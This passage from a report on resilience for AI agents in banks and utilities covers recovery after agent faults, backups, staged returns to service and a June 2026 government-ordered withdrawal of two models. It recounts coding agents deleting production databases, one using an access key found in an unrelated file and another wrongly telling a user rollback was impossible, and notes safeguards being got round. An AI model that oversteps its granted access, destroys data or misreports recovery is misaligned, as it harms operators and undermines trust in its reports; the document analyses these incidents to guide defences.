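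The agent's own account is an unreliable guide to what can be recovered. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted live data belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025).

A second copy of the agent may be running on another server, and cloud software often restarts programs that stop unexpectedly. Once the bank has cancelled the agent's logins, any request that uses them shows that a copy is still running. The bank should monitor for these requests for at least the longest interval between the agent's scheduled jobs, because a copy that works only at night would make none during the day.

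A water utility can use its equipment as an independent check on the agent's records. If the pump-scheduling agent recorded that it had closed a valve, staff can check the flow meters or send a crew to inspect the valve. They also need to find any work orders that the agent sent to contractors. The utility cannot recover water that has already left a tank, so the fallback has to start from the tank's actual level, whatever the agent had planned.

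### A debit without a credit

Suppose a customer asks to move £400 from a savings account to a current account, and the bank keeps the two accounts in separate systems. The agent debits the savings account but stops before crediting the current account, so the £400 is in neither.

In a single database, the bank could make the debit and the credit one operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Two separate systems usually offer no such operation, so staff have to find out how far the transfer got.

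| What the records show | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| No debit and no credit | Passes the order to the fallback |
| A debit, but no credit instruction | Sends the credit or reverses the debit |
| A debit and a credit instruction, but no reply | Asks the second system, or repeats the instruction with the same identifier |
| A debit and a credit | Closes the task |
| A credit, but no debit | Takes the debit if the order is valid, or else reverses the credit |

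A missing reply is the hardest case. The second system may never have received the instruction, or it may have credited the £400 and lost contact before replying. If it did credit the money and the fallback sends a new instruction, the customer receives £800.

A unique transaction identifier lets a bank retry an interrupted transfer without moving the money twice. Before the first attempt, the bank gives the transfer a number, say 7301, and includes it each time it sends the instruction. The receiving system stores the numbers it has processed. If 7301 arrives again, the system returns the earlier result and moves no money. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once.

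The protection fails if a retry uses a new number. An agent that replans the task might generate one, so ordinary program code should assign the number when the customer places the order, and the fallback must use the same number. The receiving system must also keep the numbers for long enough. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the bank retries after two days, it will make the payment again.

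To undo the debit instead, the bank makes a compensating transaction, a new entry that credits the savings account with £400. The original debit stays on the ledger, so auditors can see both entries. Before issuing the refund, the bank must make sure the second system will not complete the transfer, or the customer could receive both. The refund needs its own identifier because someone may retry it too.

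It is usually better to complete the transfer if the agent's instruction matches the customer's order, but safer to reverse it if the payee or amount is in doubt. A compensating entry cannot undo every effect. If the missing £400 caused a rent payment to fail, the bank may also have to repay charges and explain the delay to the landlord.

A program can settle most of the 150 unfinished transfers by looking up their identifiers. Investigating them all at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours of staff time.

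### Two deleted databases

Some of the best-documented cases of agents damaging live systems come from small companies using coding agents. Neither agent below was load-bearing, but both destroyed records that a service depended on.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code agent deleted the platform that DataTalks.Club uses for its online courses. The agent's operator, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes a series of small mistakes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026). He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment using a file that lists what exists. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began building duplicates when the agent ran it. Grigorev told the agent to delete them and gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded that file, which listed the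 real platform, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command.

The command also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud supplier, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands. The agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

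PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April. Its founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. It also removed the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

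PocketOS reopened with a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), confirms that the company recovered everything and mentions that it keeps off-site copies for disasters. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but accepts that the process for creating a key did not make that option obvious.

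Neither operator could have counted on such a rescue. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them on the company's support forum that deletions through the same interface were immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway has since made these deletions reversible for 48 hours.

### Restoring trust as well as service

PocketOS was running again within about 30 hours, but some new clients were missing from the restored database, even though the payment company's system still billed them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

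The Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper on agentic AI distinguishes between restoring a service and "trusted recovery". Bryan Zhang, whose Cambridge initiative worked with the regulator on the paper, writes in a foreword that this means restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. By that standard, a bank whose agent had altered account numbers would not have recovered until it had checked the numbers against customers' orders.

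A hijacked agent may have copied passwords or created new logins, so the bank would need to replace every key the agent could read and remove any unexplained login. At PocketOS, restoring the database would not by itself have disabled the key the agent found.

Customers have to wait while the bank checks its accounts, but in a joint statement on advanced AI models, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury call for firms to be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly. A bank can partly meet the need for both checks and speed by reopening in stages. If 150 of its million accounts do not reconcile, it can restrict those and reopen the rest, provided a reliable log shows which accounts the agent changed.

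### Records beyond the agent's reach

Both incidents support Perez's proposal to keep offline copies of essential records. In each case the ordinary backups disappeared along with the data, and the company recovered only because its supplier could reach data that the company could not.

A backup is out of the agent's reach only if no login the agent can find will open it. Cursor found its key in a file unrelated to its task, so an instruction to leave backups alone would have been weak protection. A commenter on Grigorev's newsletter recommends keeping backups in a separate cloud account, which is safer if the agent's computers never hold the login for it.

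The operator also has to test the copies. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and then counts the rows in one table. This proves that the backup can be restored, but the count would be the same even if an agent had changed half the account numbers.

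The proposal is weakest against gradual damage. If an agent has been altering payee details for three weeks, last night's copy contains the altered details. The bank therefore needs copies from several dates and a protected log of who or what made each change. It can then restore a copy from before the fault and reapply later changes, except those it cannot trust. The log also covers changes made since the last copy.

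Extra copies cost money and give thieves another target, and two incidents at small companies are not enough to estimate how much a bank would save by keeping them. But the essential records, such as balances, permitted payees and pump settings, are a small part of an operator's data, and losing them could stop the whole service. Keeping extra copies of those records is probably worth the cost.

### Conditions for return

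DX Research Group recommends a staged recovery that requires reconciliation, regression testing and explicit renewal of the agent's authority. Regression tests check that a correction has not broken anything that used to work. The table below shows how this approach could work at a bank, with suggested approvers.

| Condition | Evidence | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | Staff can explain the fault and, if possible, reproduce it | The incident manager, with the security team |
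| Correction tested | The agent passes the case that failed and all earlier tests | Validation staff who did not build the agent |
| Trial beside the fallback | The agent's proposals are at least as good as the fallback's decisions | The manager of the service |
| Limited traffic | Errors stay below an agreed level through a full business cycle, including payday | The service manager and the risk department |
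| Full authority | Records reconcile, and the fallback is ready to take over again | The senior executive responsible for the service |

People may disagree about what caused an interruption. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI coding tool caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025 by deleting and recreating a system. Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed misconfigured access rights, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. Both explanations are reasons to change the access rights, but only the newspaper's is a reason to change the agent too. A bank that cannot tell which explanation is right should correct both the access rights and the agent.

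Staff may be unable to reproduce a fault on demand because a language model's output varies. If the fault appeared in one of every 20 replays of an incident, the corrected agent would need 59 clean replays in a row before the bank could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. If staff never find the cause, the bank could still return the agent to service without the power it misused.

A correction can also change the agent's behaviour elsewhere. In one of DX Research Group's tests, moving a statement about fees earlier in the agent's input, without rewording it, increased the share of outputs that cited fees, from 3% to 74%. A bank should therefore rerun all its tests even after a small change to the instructions.

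In the trial alongside the fallback, the agent receives live cases and proposes actions, but only the fallback acts. At five payments a second, the agent would process 30,000 payments in 100 minutes. If a fault affects one payment in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one error would occur in that time, though staff would still have to spot the error. If the agent received only 1% of live traffic, it would take about a week to process the same number of payments.

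The agent's proposals never reach the payment system during the trial, so the agent receives no refusals or late replies. Such refusals or delays may have triggered the original fault. Running the agent on limited live traffic tests how it handles them, with caps to keep any loss small.

The service manager may be under pressure to approve the agent's return quickly, especially if 60 tired analysts are facing a growing queue. The bank can reduce the effect of that pressure by setting the error thresholds before any incident and letting validation staff refuse the return.

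AI-specific rules cover little of this. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies what an operator must preserve or when it may resume. The EU AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which high-risk systems must be able to halt. A Chinese measure on human-like chatbots requires providers to store the records if they stop a service over a major security threat. Perez finds that existing provisions almost entirely omit staged, evidence-based returns to service, such as the return of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

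DORA requires EU financial firms to perform checks and reconciliations when they recover from an IT incident, so that their data stay accurate. They must also review the causes of a major incident, but they can restart the system before finishing the review. A bank could reconcile its accounts in the morning and restart the agent that afternoon with the same instructions and permissions. If it wants a minimum trial period and a named approver, it has to write them into its own procedures.

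## When the model supplier fails or withdraws

A bank that has corrected its agent can restart it only if the supplier still provides the model. Most agents reach their language model over the internet, through a company that can change the model, run short of capacity or stop offering it. An operator can therefore lose access to the model even when the agent is working well and the operator has done nothing wrong. In June 2026 a government order cut off every user of two of the most capable models then available.

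### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small group of cyber-security partners received Mythos 5. On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

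Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

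The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter also required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis.

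An operator that learned of the letter immediately would have had less than five hours to prepare, on a Friday evening. Most customers probably had no warning. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, reports that Anthropic's own apps switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but that programs calling Fable 5 directly received errors. A company that had built an agent on Fable 5 would have needed its own automatic switch to another model.

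Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models then returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

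For almost three weeks, nobody could tell customers when the models would return. An operator would have had to choose between waiting and rebuilding its agent around another model, without knowing which would take longer.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so an agent that reads software logs might now get some answers from a different model. An operator that restarted such an agent on 1 July without testing it again would have been relying on out-of-date test results.

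### Recorded effects on operators

Accounts from June do not describe any payment service, fraud control or utility failing because of the withdrawal. The clearest effects were on security teams. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying the halt would cut short experiments in finding software flaws. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

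Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from cyber attacks, and the network company Cisco kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, lost access. *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (BankInfoSecurity, 2026) reports that experts were meanwhile telling operational technology security teams that they did not need Mythos. That advice suggests these teams did not depend on it heavily, though nobody appears to have measured this.

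JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off employees in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Anthropic's licence agreement with Goldman Sachs rules out use in Greater China. An operator with offices in several countries can therefore lose access to a model in one of them because of its contract alone.

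The lack of recorded outages is weak evidence that essential services could easily cope with losing a model. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came, too short a time for a careful bank to test it and put it in charge of anything important. If the order had covered a model that banks had used for a year, many more agents would have stopped. An order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act could have that effect.

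### Why a model is harder to replace than a server

If a server breaks, the operator can start the same program on another one and expect the same results. But a replacement language model may handle the same instructions differently, even if it scores just as well on general tests.

The bank in the earlier example receives 5,000 fraud alerts a day and has staff who can clear 1,000. If it replaced a model that refers 10% of alerts to staff with one that refers a third, the backlog would grow by about 670 alerts a day. The bank would miss its deadlines within days, even if the new model made no more mistakes than the old one.

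Models also differ in how they use tools. One may wait for each reply before taking the next step, while another sends several requests at once and could release a payment before the fraud check is complete. Small differences in accuracy add up over a long task. If an agent needs 20 correct tool calls to repair a payment and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes about 98% of repairs without an error. At 99% per call, the figure falls to about 82%.

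The new model should not automatically inherit the old one's permissions. A bank might let an agent release payments of up to £1,000 because it had made few errors in a year. The replacement has no such record, so it should start with a lower limit, which leaves more work for staff. The contract and data-protection approvals also name a particular supplier, so the bank may not be allowed to send customers' records to a different one.

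Test results do not carry over either. The bank could rerun its stored test cases in an hour or two, but it would still have to correct the failures and try the agent on live work, which would take too long for an agent with a *T* of a few hours.

An informal survey by the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of financial and technology firms convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, found limited choice of both models and computing power, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). It also found that firms relied more on models hosted by suppliers than on models they ran themselves, and one participant suggested this could make switching harder. These are members' views, and the minutes give no figures. There is little published evidence on how long banks or utilities take to change models, or how often the change fails.

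### Older versions, second suppliers and local models

An operator can prepare a substitute model in several ways, and each covers different failures.

| Substitute | Keeps working when | Stops working when | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version from the same supplier | The supplier changes or withdraws its newest model | The supplier's whole service fails, or it retires the old version | Repeated tests, and possibly weaker resistance to attack |
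| Tested model from another supplier | The first supplier fails or loses permission to operate | Both suppliers share the failed part, or a restriction covers both | A second set of tests, contracts and logins |
| Model on the operator's own computers | Suppliers, clouds or the internet connection fail | The operator's own equipment or power fails | Hardware, security updates and specialist staff |

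An older version would have been enough in June, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Dragos and Cisco could continue with their preview. An older version is also the cheapest option, because the bank already has the contract and logins and may have old test results. But it gives no protection if the supplier closes or its login service fails.

A second supplier covers those events, unless the same government decision affects both companies. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold at the time, but its older GPT-5.5 remained available. A bank whose main agent uses one of the most capable models would therefore be safer with a less capable model as its backup, if that model can do the work.

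A locally run model gives an operator the most independence from suppliers. Once the operator has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, no supplier can switch off that copy. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, cites evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that such models may be only four to eight months behind the leading models in cyber-security tasks. The lag could be different in payment or fraud work. A water company that ran a local model at the pumping station could keep its schedule if the internet connection failed, but a power cut there would stop both the model and the pumps.

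The substitute also needs continual testing. A bank could send it 5% of live payments all year. If the bank handled five payments a second, the substitute would process 21,600 a day, enough to reveal most changes in its behaviour within days. The bank would also learn whether the substitute's logins and data connections still worked.

Capacity is another constraint. Suppose two suppliers serve 60% and 40% of the market. If the larger one fails and all its customers switch, demand on the smaller one rises to two and a half times its usual level. The October 2025 edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* had already listed capacity limits as a risk, along with disruption from model updates. If a bank has not reserved capacity in its contract, its tested substitute may refuse most of its requests.

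### Two suppliers on one cloud

Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent. The chance that both are down at once is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose both suppliers run their models on the same cloud, which is itself down 0.5% of the time. The bank has no model when the cloud is down, or when the cloud is up and both suppliers have failed:

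0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.5%

That is about 45 hours a year, roughly 50 times as much.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no model | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier on the cloud | 1.5% | 131 |
| Two suppliers on the same cloud | 0.51% | 45 |
| Two suppliers on separate clouds, each down 0.5% of the time | 0.02% | 2 |

A second supplier is still worthwhile when both run on the same cloud, because it removes about two-thirds of the downtime. With both suppliers in place, halving each one's own failures would cut the bank's downtime by only about 40 minutes a year, while moving one of them to a separate cloud would cut it by about 43 hours.

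Besides sharing a cloud, suppliers may rely on the same models or login services, as the Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper pointed out. A bank should ask each supplier which clouds and models it uses, then disconnect one supplier in a test to see whether the other still works.

Bank customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. In December 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that people keep a second bank account in case of outages, according to YAC News' *AI minister suggests second bank accounts as outages hit banking* (2026). But a failure in a shared cloud or card network can cut off customers of several banks at once, so both accounts may be unavailable.

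These percentages describe ordinary faults. A withdrawal like the one in June lasts about 5% of a year, and no one could have predicted it from uptime records.

### Oversight of technology suppliers

A single bank has little power to make a large cloud or AI company reveal what it depends on. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial authorities some direct powers over suppliers that many firms use.

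Under DORA, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how much disruption its failure would cause, how many important firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. One of the three then leads oversight of the supplier and can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but its recommendations are not binding. If the supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of the service. A bank that depended on the supplier would then need its substitute immediately or soon after.

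The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the list included no specialist model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The authorities have to update the list every year. According to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, the authorities have since been asking critical suppliers how they manage AI-related cyber risks and how they would keep their services running.

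Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set resilience rules for those suppliers, require incident reports and give them directions. In April 2026 the chair of the Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal (2026). A Treasury minister said the government expected to make its first designation decisions during the year but would not name the companies under consideration. In mid-July UK Finance still described putting the regime into operation as future work.

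Both regimes could help with ordinary failures, for example by making a supplier rehearse the loss of a data centre, but they could not have stopped the June withdrawal because European and British supervisors cannot overrule an American export order. Both also apply only to suppliers to the financial sector, so a water company using the same model as a bank has no equivalent authority examining the supplier on its behalf.

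### Warnings about shared dependence

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The warning mainly concerns attackers who use AI, but it also covers the financial sector's dependence on a few AI companies, which depend in turn on cloud providers and widely used software. Most leading AI companies are outside the EU, which the board considers a strategic and geopolitical risk. It calls for measures to secure access to new models for the whole EU.

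According to UK Finance's summary of the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), an attack on a common supplier or a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Members of the AI consortium distinguished fast failures, such as a supplier's outage that could spread within minutes, from slow ones, such as similar errors at many firms that might go unnoticed until somebody compared the firms' results.

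The Dubai paper warned that defensive actions can spread disruption when many firms take them together, and changing models is one such action. Suppose 20 banks use the same model for their fraud agents, and a credible report suggests that criminals can hijack it. A second supplier has spare capacity for only two more banks. One bank could switch without its customers noticing. But if all 20 try to switch within the same hour, 18 will have to use weaker fallbacks that make them easier targets for criminals, even though each bank made a reasonable decision with the information it had.

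Security updates can have a similar effect. The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI to uncover so many software flaws that firms may have to choose between leaving some unpatched and testing fixes less thoroughly. If many banks installed the same faulty update, they could all go offline at once.

A supervisor can see more of this than a single bank can, because it could ask banks which substitutes they plan to use and compare the answers. It could also help them agree on an order for switching, as the waterworks in the earlier example would agree their delays with the grid operator. In the 20-bank example, the two places might go to the banks with the weakest fallbacks. Coordination takes time, though, so a bank whose agent is already sending money to criminals should not wait its turn.

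These warnings are based on expert analysis and experience with other technology. None documents a case in which an AI model's failure stopped several banks at once.

### Whether to require a substitute

DORA requires financial firms to assess how easily they could replace a supplier and to have an exit plan for services that support critical functions. It does not require them to have a second supplier ready. A regulator could make operators keep a tested substitute for every load-bearing agent.

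The June 2026 withdrawal supports such a rule. It came with almost no notice and lasted far longer than any *T* in the earlier examples, and no customer could have prevented it. An operator also has too little reason to prepare voluntarily, because its customers and other banks bear part of the harm when it fails.

Whether a substitute is worth its cost depends on how often such events occur. In the earlier example, 60 analysts covered £600,000 of the £1 million at risk each day, and fixed rules decided the remaining £400,000. If the rules stopped half of that, the bank would lose £200,000 a day. A second model that prevented all of this loss would save £3.8 million over a 19-day withdrawal. If it cost £1 million a year to keep ready, it would pay for itself if such withdrawals happened more often than about once every four years. An older version that cost £200,000 a year would break even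 at one such withdrawal every 19 years, but it would help only if the supplier's other models remained available. These figures are invented and leave out shorter outages, harm to customers and regulatory penalties, all of which would strengthen the case for a substitute.

A second supplier also gives attackers another way in. It receives customers' records, and its agent holds keys to the bank's systems. If each supplier has a 1% chance of leaking those records in a year, using two raises the chance of at least one leak to about 2%. The bank could send the second supplier only invented cases until an emergency, but it would lose the evidence that regular live work provides. Routing both models through the same control layer, with the same payee lists and caps, limits what a hijacked substitute could do with money but does not protect records the supplier already has.

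A broad mandate could also create new concentration, because there are so few suppliers that most banks might name the same second one. If that supplier failed, many banks would lose their protection at once. Small firms would find the cost hardest to bear, and some might give up agents that work well or buy a ready-made pair of models from a cloud company that hosts both.

A narrower rule, like the one suggested earlier for all fallbacks, would avoid some of these problems. It could apply only to load-bearing agents and require the operator to show in a live test that a fallback independent of the supplier can take over within *T* and continue for several weeks. The operator would still have to choose how long an absence to plan for, and the June withdrawal suggests that a weekend is too short.
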